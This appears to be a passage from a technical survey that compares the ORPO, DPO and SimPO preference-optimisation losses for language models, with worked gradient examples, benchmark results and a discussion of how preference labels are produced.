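$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_c \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_c \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

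The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response. The second falls as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one, and λ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model.

The ORPO paper says odds of k mean that the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not. Because P is an average over tokens, that holds at most for a typical token. A 40-token response with a P of 0.5 has odds of 1, but the model's chance of writing the whole response is about one in a trillion.

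The gradient of the ratio term, before multiplying by λ, is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}} = -\delta \left[\frac{\nabla \log P(y_c \mid x)}{1 - P(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\nabla \log P(y_r \mid x)}{1 - P(y_r \mid x)}\right], \qquad \delta = \left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_c \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_r \mid x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The weight δ works like the sigmoid weights in DPO and SimPO. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has much higher odds than the chosen one, and close to 0 when it has much lower odds.

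Only ORPO has the factor 1/(1 − P). It increases with the likelihood P, from 1.1 when P is 0.1 to 2 when P is 0.5 and 10 when P is 0.9, so it amplifies the gradient most when the likelihood is high. Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, which contradicts the formula. Their next sentence matches the formula, since it says that adaptation to the chosen responses speeds up as their likelihood increases.

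The factor adds most to the downward push on rejected responses when the model is likely to write them. For chosen responses, the factor grows without limit as P approaches 1, but δ shrinks at the same rate. Their product approaches the odds of the rejected response, so the gradient doesn't explode.

### Odds or probabilities

Hong and colleagues chose odds because they expected a ratio of probabilities to suppress rejected responses too strongly. Suppose the chosen response has a P of 0.5. Reducing the loss on the ratio to 0.127 requires a log-ratio of 2, so the rejected response's P must fall to 0.07 with a probability ratio, but only to 0.12 with an odds ratio. The difference matters more when preference training and SFT happen together, because the model has not yet adapted to the kind of text in the dataset.

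They tested this by training on UltraFeedback with each ratio under the same settings. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit.

Much of this advantage may come from scale. When Hong and colleagues drew pairs of probabilities at random between 0 and 1, the log odds ratio varied more widely than the log-probability ratio. Their standard deviations work out to about 2.6 and 1.4. Multiplying the log-probability ratio by 2, as SimPO does with its β, raises its standard deviation to about 2.8. In the example above, the rejected response's P would then need to fall only to 0.18.

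Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that ORPO also improves when its log odds are multiplied by a tuned β. The original loss implicitly fixes β at 1.

### The 2024 results and later tests

The best of the original models, Mistral-ORPO-β, won 12.20% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, without correction for length. The β is only a version label. The model trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, with no separate SFT stage. Zephyr-β, built from the same Mistral base with SFT followed by DPO, scored 10.99%. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the result shows that a single stage of training on preference pairs could match a well-known two-stage model.

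Hong and colleagues also trained three small OPT models with each method. They used a separate 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on preference pairs from the same dataset, to determine which response was better.

| ORPO's win rate against | 125M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Helpful and Harmless | 41.7% | 49.4% | 70.9% |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 48.8% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| SFT, Helpful and Harmless | 84.0% | 82.7% | 78.0% |
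| PPO, Helpful and Harmless | 66.1% | 79.4% | 65.9% |

ORPO did better against DPO as model size increased on both datasets, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the DPO runs may have been weak. They used five times the learning rate of the original DPO experiments and ran for three epochs, while ORPO ran for ten. Hong and colleagues picked checkpoints by evaluation loss, which may be a poor guide for DPO, since Rafailov and colleagues later found no clear relationship between training loss and win rate. On Llama 2 7B, SFT followed by DPO produced output that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate, which suggests a problem with the training setup.

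ORPO also made responses to the same prompt more alike. Hong and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 160 prompts and measured their similarity with embeddings from a Gemini model. For Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after SFT and DPO. Across different prompts, similarity was lower for ORPO (0.52) than for DPO (0.60), so ORPO's responses varied more with the prompt.

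ORPO did less well in later tests. Meng and colleagues tuned each method and compared them in four setups. ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was below DPO's in all four, by 0.4 points on Mistral-Base and by 11.8 on Llama-3-Instruct. *Aligning to What?* (2025) scored responses from Llama models with two reward models. On the first, DPO averaged 0.071 and ORPO averaged 0.062, about the same as base models with no preference training. DPO also scored higher on the second.

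### One pair through the three losses

The losses can disagree, for example, on a pair in which the chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one and the policy gives both a higher probability than the reference model does.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 | 20 |
| Log-probability, policy | −40 | −16 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −44 | −18 |
| Log-ratio | 4 | 2 |
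| Average log-probability per token | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| P | 0.368 | 0.449 |
| Odds | 0.582 | 0.816 |

DPO uses the log-ratios, SimPO uses the averages and ORPO uses the odds. The last two rows of the next table give the size of the gradient with respect to a single token's log-probability, which is how strongly the loss pushes that log-probability up or down.

| | DPO (β = 0.1) | SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) | ORPO (λ = 0.1) |
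|---|---|---|---|
| Score of chosen response | 0.4 | −2.0 | −0.541 |
| Score of rejected response | 0.2 | −1.6 | −0.203 |
| Difference, minus any target margin | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.338 |
| Loss | 0.598 | 1.620 | 1.088 |
| Upward push on each chosen token | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Downward push on each rejected token | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.005 |

Under DPO, the pair is correctly ordered because the chosen response's log-probability has risen more since training began. Under SimPO and ORPO, it is wrongly ordered because a typical token in the rejected response is still more probable. ORPO's loss is almost entirely its SFT term, which contributes 1.000, while the ratio term contributes 0.1 × 0.876. The three losses are on different scales, so SimPO's higher value does not mean it fits the pair worse.

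DPO pushes every token in the pair equally hard, up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. SimPO pushes each rejected token twice as hard as each chosen token, because the rejected response is half as long. ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and its upward push on a chosen token is about five times its downward push on a rejected one.

### The common form

Each loss takes the negative log-sigmoid of a difference between two scores. With s for the score, γ for an optional target margin, and a and b for the weights of the two terms, all three fit

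$$\mathcal{L} = -a \log \sigma\big(s(x, y_c) - s(x, y_r) - \gamma\big) - \frac{b}{|y_c|} \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

| | Score s | γ | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β log(π/π_ref) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SimPO | β log P | Positive | 1 | 0 |
| ORPO | log(P/(1 − P)) | 0 | λ | 1 |

The log-sigmoid comes from the Bradley-Terry model, so each loss treats its score as a reward that explains the preference label. Only DPO derives its score from a reinforcement learning objective, so Lambert describes ORPO as inspired by DPO rather than derived from it.

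ORPO's score is closely related to SimPO's. The difference between the log odds of the two responses is

$$\log P(y_c \mid x) - \log P(y_r \mid x) + \log \frac{1 - P(y_r \mid x)}{1 - P(y_c \mid x)}$$

When both values of P are small, the last term is close to zero and the ratio term approaches SimPO's loss with β = 1 and γ = 0. For average log-probabilities of −5.0 and −4.8, the log odds differ by −0.2015, compared with −0.2 for the log-probabilities that SimPO uses. In the worked pair, where the averages are −1.0 and −0.8, the log odds differ by −0.338 and the log-probabilities again by −0.2. For averages of −0.1 and −0.2, the log odds differ by 0.74, more than seven times the difference in log-probability. ORPO's ratio term therefore behaves roughly like SimPO with a β of 1/(1 − P), which grows as the model assigns higher probability to the responses.

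The odds rise whenever P rises, so SimPO and ORPO always put two responses in the same order. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses this kind of agreement to sort 33 preference methods. Its algorithm, Opal, reduces each objective to a standard form and treats two as equivalent if their forms match. Opal places SimPO and ORPO in one class, and DPO in another with nine other methods, several of them derived from game theory.

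That equivalence is only about which response each method ranks higher, so it doesn't predict how training will go. On the worked pair, SimPO and ORPO rank the responses in the same order, but their gradients on the rejected tokens differ greatly in size. The scores Gaikwad compares also leave out ORPO's SFT term, which accounts for most of its gradient.

### Memory, data and the separate SFT stage

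| | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in memory | Policy and reference model, unless the developer stores the reference log-probabilities in advance | Policy | Policy |
| Log-probabilities per pair | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| SFT before preference training | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Data | Demonstrations, then preference pairs | Demonstrations, then preference pairs | Preference pairs |
| Main settings | β | β and γ | λ |

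Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO. As with SimPO, this cuts training time by less than half, because a training step also includes a backward pass through the policy.

DPO and SimPO need a chosen response that is better than the rejected one. ORPO also trains the model to imitate the chosen response, so that response should be good enough to serve as a demonstration. If both answers are poor but one is slightly better, a model trained with DPO could still learn something useful from the difference, but ORPO would also train it to write the slightly better answer.

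Skipping the SFT stage may not be worthwhile either. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that ORPO's SFT term is partly redundant, because the ratio term can be rewritten as

$$-\log P_c - \log(1 - P_r) + \log\big[P_c(1 - P_r) + P_r(1 - P_c)\big]$$

where P_c and P_r are the values of P for the chosen and rejected responses. The first part is the SFT loss again. In the worked pair, the three parts are 1.000, 0.597 and −0.720, which add up to the 0.876 above. The redundancy is not complete, since the ratio term's pull on the chosen response fades as the rejected one becomes unlikely, while the SFT term's pull stays constant.

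The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model first and then trained it on the ratio term alone, without the SFT term. This two-stage version worked better than the original in their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Meng and colleagues had also found that ORPO worked better when it started from a fine-tuned model than from a base model.

The extra stage can work with little data. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, before preference training. With 5% to 10% of the data, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with the full dataset.

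### What the SFT term buys

ORPO's SFT term helps preserve abilities that preference training can damage. The clearest evidence is from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark on which Meng and colleagues tested models from their four setups. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned models, so the differences come from the losses and their settings rather than from ORPO's ability to skip a separate fine-tuning stage.

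| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |

ORPO lowered Llama-3-Instruct's score by only four points, while DPO and SimPO both lowered it much more. ORPO improved both base models. On Mistral-Instruct, however, ORPO lowered the score by almost four points, while DPO lowered it by almost none.

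Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's advantage to its SFT term, which directly opposes likelihood displacement. Displacement may be especially harmful in mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution can differ by a single token, such as the 4 in "2 + 2 = 4".

Other losses in the same experiments show that an SFT term is neither necessary nor sufficient to preserve accuracy, though it seems to help. SLiC-HF and CPO both kept accuracy above 66% on Llama-3-Instruct. CPO combines an SFT term with log-probabilities that are not normalised for length. RRHF also has an SFT term, but it reduced accuracy on Mistral-Base to 4.8%. KTO, which learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, has no SFT term and raised the same model's accuracy to 38.5%.

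Meng and colleagues tested this more directly by adding an SFT term to SimPO. Comparing the result with ORPO shows how much of the difference the term explains. The preference labels came from ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than the one used for the Instruct results in the previous table.

| Loss | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.7 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 54.5 | 48.2 |
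| SimPO | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| SimPO with an SFT term | 64.1 | 41.4 |
| ORPO | 66.7 | 38.1 |

On both benchmarks, the SFT term closed more than three-quarters of the gap between SimPO and ORPO. For this model, most of the gap therefore seems to come from that term, and much less from the choice between odds and probabilities.

The drop in chat performance may occur because the SFT term trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses, which the starting model wrote itself in this setup. The term keeps pulling the policy towards these responses no matter how probable they have become, which limits how far the ranking term can move the policy elsewhere.

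Raising λ weakens the SFT term's relative influence. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ. At 0.1, the chosen responses became more probable, but the rejected ones did not become less probable, and the two probabilities stayed close. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less. At 1.0, both became less probable, so displacement occurred despite the SFT term. The gradient on the worked pair fits this pattern. With λ at 1, the downward push on each rejected token would be 0.053, slightly more than the upward push of 0.048 on each chosen token.

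On MT-Bench, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the model's grades for mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but raised them for role-play, the humanities and science. This evidence is tentative because each category has only about ten questions, but it is consistent with the trade-off between GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2.

How much imitation helps may also depend on the model's size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), SFT alone gave a 3-billion-parameter model 18.4% accuracy, compared with 14.4% for DPO and 6.9% for SimPO, which was worse than no training. At 7 billion parameters the order reversed, with SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%. The low scores at 3 billion parameters suggest that no method worked well at that size, so the reversal is weak evidence about which one to use on a capable model.

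### The label as a fixed input

Every loss in this family takes the label as given and uses it to decide which response is y_c and which is y_r. The loss has no other information about how good either response is. Lambert notes that DPO treats every preference pair as equally important because it has no reward model to rate the responses. The gradient weights do vary between pairs, but they depend on the current policy (and, for DPO, the reference model), not on how strongly or reliably the annotator preferred one response.

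For example, swapping the label on the worked pair raises DPO's loss from 0.598 to 0.798. It lowers SimPO's from 1.620 to 1.037 and ORPO's from 1.088 to 0.854, because the policy already gives the newly chosen response a higher average log-probability. A low loss therefore shows only that the policy agrees with the label. If the swapped label is wrong, all three losses will train the policy towards the worse response, and ORPO's will also train it to imitate that response as a demonstration. The calculation is the same whether the label came from a person or a model.

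## Whether the loss or the labels matter more

In most experiments, better preference pairs improve a model more than a better loss does, provided that the developer tunes each loss properly. The main exception is ORPO in its original form, because its SFT term limits chat performance whatever the data.

### The 2024 comparison

Meng and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models with each loss. For each model, they used the same pairs of its own responses, labelled by PairRM, across all the losses. GPT-4 Turbo judged the outputs of the trained models.

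| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | Mistral-Instruct (7B) | Llama-3-Instruct (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| ORPO | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 44.7 |

SimPO led DPO by about five points on both models, but results on other benchmarks were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by only 1.2 points on Llama, with 95% confidence intervals of about two points either side of each score. On the same benchmark, ORPO beat DPO on Mistral, 20.8% to 16.3%. The methods' scores barely differed on MT-Bench.

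The researchers fixed the batch size at 128 and trained for one epoch. For every method they searched four learning rates, and they also searched three values of β for DPO, four of λ for ORPO, and two of β and six of γ for SimPO. A full search would take 12 runs for DPO, 16 for ORPO and 48 for SimPO. Reporting the best result slightly favours the method with the most runs. If every setting were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, SimPO's best score would be about 0.8 points higher than DPO's on average, which is too little to explain its lead on AlpacaEval 2.

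### Replacing the labeller

Meng and colleagues later replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, and repeated the Llama experiment.

| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 7.9 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 9.6 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 9.0 |

The new labels explain only part of SimPO's gain, because the researchers also raised its β from 2.5 to 10 and its γ from 1.4 to 3. They had already noticed that a β of about 10 could work better on this model. They do not say whether they retuned DPO and ORPO. But the six other losses in the comparison also improved, by 1.0 to 11.2 points, so the new labels are probably the main cause.

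The gains from better labels are roughly twice SimPO's lead over DPO. DPO with ArmoRM's labels beat SimPO with PairRM's, by 48.2% to 44.7%. But ORPO was weak enough that even with ArmoRM's labels it scored below DPO with PairRM's.

Meng and colleagues suggest that differences between algorithms shrink as the data improve. With better data, DPO caught up with SimPO on the raw win rate, at 47.5% each, and SimPO kept its lead on the length-controlled win rate by writing shorter responses. But ORPO went from 10.5 points behind DPO on the raw win rate to 13.7 points behind.

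The new labels also had a much smaller effect on other tests. Scores on Arena-Hard rose by 2.4 to 2.7 points. The average over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics rose by 0.5 points for DPO, 1.6 for ORPO and 2.5 for SimPO.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels and submitted the result to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. In September 2024 the trained model ranked 25th and the original ranked 36th. Human voters, like GPT-4 Turbo, therefore rated the trained model above the original, but the vote included no DPO version, so the effect of the loss can't be separated from that of the labels.

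### Better labels select better responses

Replacing the reward model can change the text the policy trains on, as well as which response in a pair is labeled better. With five candidates per prompt, ArmoRM and PairRM may rank different responses as best and worst.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* examines how much the quality of the chosen and rejected responses matters. The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They then varied the quality of either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed, and averaged the results over three runs.

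| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by at most 2.9 points. A larger difference in quality between the two responses also helped little on its own. Keeping the chosen responses and substituting worse rejected ones raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Results on a smaller set of Open Assistant prompts followed the same pattern.

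The study's theoretical explanation treats chosen and rejected responses as independent draws from two distributions, π_c and π_r. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, π_r cancels π_ref and the policy reproduces the chosen responses. The researchers conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. With β at the usual 0.1, the limit is looser. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, and A makes up 75% of the chosen responses. The best policy writes A 75% of the time when β is 1, but more than 99.99% of the time when β is 0.1. If the most common chosen responses are also the best, DPO could therefore exceed the average quality of the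 chosen responses by concentrating on the most common ones.

The researchers also tested whether the model needs rejected responses at all. Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone gave a win rate of 35.8%, and DPO scored 37.6% when it paired the same responses with rejected ones from the current policy. The push against rejected responses almost cancels out here when β is small, because raising or lowering the probability of all of a policy's own samples equally has no average effect on the policy. However, DPO on the best and worst responses scored three to five points higher than supervised fine-tuning on tests of knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness.

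One reward model ranked all the responses, so the study shows how response quality affects DPO but does not compare labellers. It also does not test SimPO or ORPO.

### Comparing datasets and algorithms

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied the dataset and the algorithm on the same starting model, Tülu 2 13B. They trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks. The average was 56.8 before training and between 51.5 and 61.0 afterwards. The two lowest averages came from training on Chatbot Arena votes, which improved instruction following but reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. The other 12 datasets gave averages between 56.2 and 61.0.

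Five of the datasets were also used to compare DPO with PPO, with the same labelled pairs for both. PPO did better on all five, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. Changing the dataset changed DPO's average score by as much as 6.3 points.

These datasets differ in their prompts, responses and size as well as in who labelled them, so the gap does not measure label quality alone. UltraFeedback allows a closer test because it gives each response both an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing pairs by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score raised DPO's benchmark average from 60.3 to 61.0. This 0.7-point gain equals PPO's average advantage over DPO.

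Ivison and colleagues conclude that accurate preferences matter more than how good the responses are. This is compatible with the evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters most, because a more accurate labeller picks better responses from the same candidates. The chosen responses therefore improve even though the same models wrote them.

A better reward model did not reliably produce a better policy in their PPO experiments. When they used reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model, replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one increased the gain over the starting model from 5.8 points to 10.3. After PPO training, the same replacement raised the policy's average only from 62.2 to 62.8. A third reward model, with 70 billion parameters and more varied training data, increased the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.1% to 31.6%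 but lowered the overall average to 61.8. AlpacaEval 2 can therefore exaggerate the benefit of a better reward model, which is a reason for caution about the gains from ArmoRM.

### Selecting pairs from existing datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public datasets using the same DPO training settings and evaluated the resulting models on 14 benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model averaged 50.1 before DPO training and between 50.2 and 54.0 afterwards, depending on the dataset. The best dataset was TuluDPO, with about 270,000 pairs. A set of programming pairs raised the model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%.

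The researchers then checked the labels with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, it agreed with the existing label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some disagreements may be the reward model's mistakes, and others may involve responses of nearly equal quality.

They built a new mixture, UltraMix, in stages. The first version kept pairs with well-written prompts if the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one and the chosen response's score was high enough. With 170,000 pairs, it beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama 3.1 and did worse at programming and following instructions. They then added 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs and 3,000 pairs on information-seeking and reasoning. This raised the lead over TuluDPO to 2.1 points, so most of the gain came from restoring a better balance of tasks, not from the initial filtering.

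Djuhera and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the final mixture produced the highest average score on all of them. It beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points with 30% fewer pairs. They used only DPO, so the study shows that data selection matters but not how its effect compares with that of changing the loss.

### Tuned losses on the same pairs

In a 2026 conference paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues made the opposite comparison, keeping the data fixed and changing the loss. They fine-tuned each base model on UltraChat and then trained it on the same UltraFeedback pairs with eight losses. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. For ORPO, they used their two-stage version with a tunable β.

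On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.6% before preference training, 19.0% after DPO, 20.9% after ORPO and 21.5% after SimPO. The confidence intervals are about ±2 points, so the ranking of the three losses is uncertain. On the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4o judged a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the winner in between 90.2% and 91.6% of comparisons with each of the three losses.

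ORPO performs much better than it did in 2024, largely because its training has changed. In a separate experiment that used only UltraFeedback, the original ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Moving the SFT term into a separate stage raised ORPO to 24.1%. In the main experiment, tuning β added another 3.5 points to the two-stage version. ORPO's earlier deficit is therefore better explained by the SFT term and the missing β than by its use of odds.

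### Where the choice of loss still matters

Gorbatovski and colleagues found the clearest difference between pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, and pointwise losses, which push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. DPO, SimPO, ORPO and IPO are pairwise. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard when trained with these four, and between 13.5% and 17.3% when trained with four pointwise losses. Of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four, this split gives the largest difference in favour of the first group (p = 1/70, or 0.014).

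A pointwise loss can remain high even when the ranking is already correct. Suppose the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one scores 3. A pairwise log-sigmoid loss depends only on the gap of 2, so it is 0.13. ASFT, the simplest pointwise loss in the comparison, gives 3.06, nearly all of it because the rejected response's score is above zero. Lowering both scores by 4 cuts ASFT's loss to 0.63 without changing the ranking or the pairwise loss.

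The researchers suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity on such shifts instead of on pairs it still ranks wrongly. Their explanation fits the two cases where the types of loss differ little. On easy summaries, the model has capacity to spare. On UltraFeedback, a 3-billion-parameter model may have too little capacity to learn the hard pairs with either type of loss.

The choice of pairwise loss can also affect results, but which loss does better can depend on the benchmark. On Mistral 7B with the same training pairs, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO was slightly ahead, with a length-controlled win rate of 24.5% to SimPO's 23.1%.

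The amount of supervised fine-tuning also matters. When the starting model had been fine-tuned on only 1% to 5% of UltraChat, DPO and IPO did better than the methods without a reference model. A developer with few demonstrations may therefore have a reason to use a reference model despite the extra memory and computation.

There is less evidence on reasoning. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments on Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, pairwise losses matched or beat pointwise ones. Using odds rather than a ratio to the reference model made no consistent difference. These models are larger than most in the 2024 studies, but still small by 2026 standards. The SFT term in the original ORPO can also help preserve mathematical ability, as the earlier GSM8K results showed.

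In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO beat DPO by an average of 2.9 points on coding. This gap was much smaller than the one Xu and colleagues found. PPO led by 1.3 points on reasoning but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The PPO models were also far more likely to work through math problems step by step, even when the prompt contained no examples of this.

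## How models produce preference labels

Preference data usually affect a trained model more than the choice of loss does, so the source of the labels matters. Instead of paying annotators, a developer can prompt a language model to judge responses, score them with an existing reward model, or have a model apply a list of written principles. A developer can also pair responses from a stronger and a weaker model, which requires no judge. People still contribute to each method, but earlier in the process, where their influence is easier to overlook.

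### From prompts to labelled pairs

The developer first collects prompts, usually from public datasets or real conversations, and removes any that overlap with the benchmarks. One or more language models then write several responses to each prompt. Using many models gives a wide range of quality and style, while sampling from the model being trained keeps the data on-policy.

A judge model receives the prompt, the responses and some written criteria. It may grade each response or pick the better of two. When it compares two, their order can affect the verdict. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested SteamSHP, an open reward model that reads both responses together, on human preferences between helpful answers. SteamSHP agreed with the human label 72.0% of the time when the preferred response came first but only 38.8% when it came second, an average of 55.4%, which is not much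 better than guessing.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses, and average the two probabilities. Suppose a judge's log-odds favour response A by 0.5, but the judge also adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. It gives A a probability of 0.82 when A comes first and 0.38 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, close to the 0.62 that an unbiased judge would give. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the unbiased probability exactly. Swapping cannot remove a bias that doesn't depend on order, such as a preference for longer answers.

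The developer then turns the judge's answer into a label. A hard label records only the winner, as an annotator's choice would. A soft label also records how confident the judge is. If the judge has to answer A or B, the developer can read off the probabilities of those two tokens and divide each by their sum. Probabilities of 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, with the rest spread over other tokens, give A a soft label of 0.75. Writing q for the soft label of the first response and d for the first response's reward minus the second's, the loss is

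$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-d)$$

The reward can come from a reward model or, in DPO, be the policy's implicit reward. The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals q, where d is the difference in reward between the two responses and q is the label. For a label of 0.75, the loss is therefore lowest at a difference of log 3, or about 1.10. With a hard label, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling however large the difference becomes, a problem Azar and colleagues identified in DPO.

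Developers usually filter the pairs before training, for example by dropping ties and very long texts. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) leaves out UltraFeedback examples longer than 2,048 tokens.

### A prompted judge: UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They sent each prompt to four models chosen at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, so that a recognisable writing style would not always signal a good or bad answer.

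To vary the responses further, the researchers added a randomly chosen principle to each request, describing the kind of answer the model should give. They wrote one principle by hand for each of four qualities: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 then wrote ten more for each quality, using the handwritten one as an example.

GPT-4 also graded the responses from 1 to 5 on each of the same four qualities. Its instructions defined each score and required a reason for the one it gave. It received all four responses to a prompt together, which was meant to keep its grading consistent. Cui and colleagues do not mention swapping the order of the responses at this step.

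In a separate pass, GPT-4 saw one response at a time, wrote a critique and gave an overall score. The researchers trained one reward model on these overall scores and another on the average of the four grades. The two models did about equally well on three datasets of human preferences. On the fourth, which compares answers to questions that require web research, the model trained on averaged grades was 65.2% accurate and the one trained on overall scores was 62.0% accurate. The averaged grades may have worked better there because separate grades are more precise, or because GPT-4 was more consistent when it could see the responses side by side. Ivison and colleagues also got better results with the averaged grades in later experiments with DPO.

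Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, turned these grades into preference pairs, creating the version of the dataset that many later studies use, with about 61,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing. They used the response with the highest average grade as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They did not always reject the lowest-graded response because they expected a random choice to add variety and make the task harder.

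Suppose four responses have average grades of 4.5, 4.25, 3.0 and 2.0. The first is always the chosen response, and the rejected one is picked uniformly at random from the other three. The pair may be 4.5 against 2.0 or a near-tie of 4.5 against 4.25. Both pairs get the same hard label, so this conversion discards how much better GPT-4 considered the chosen response.

Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs with DPO, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2 Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. But GPT-4 graded both Zephyr's training data and the MT-Bench answers, so Zephyr may have scored higher because it had learned GPT-4's preferences.

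Tunstall and colleagues say that Zephyr required no human annotation, and nobody did label its preference pairs. However, human preferences had already shaped the judge, GPT-4, which their results table lists as aligned with RLHF. People also wrote the grading instructions and many of the prompts. Cui and colleagues added no conversations about safety to UltraFeedback, and they warn that models trained on it could still produce toxic text if someone tried to provoke it.

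### A reward model: SimPO's Instruct data

A developer can also use only the prompts from UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues did this in their Instruct setups, where PairRM ranked five responses from the starting model to each prompt. They generated all the data in a single pass, whereas the earlier method they adapted repeats the process in rounds.

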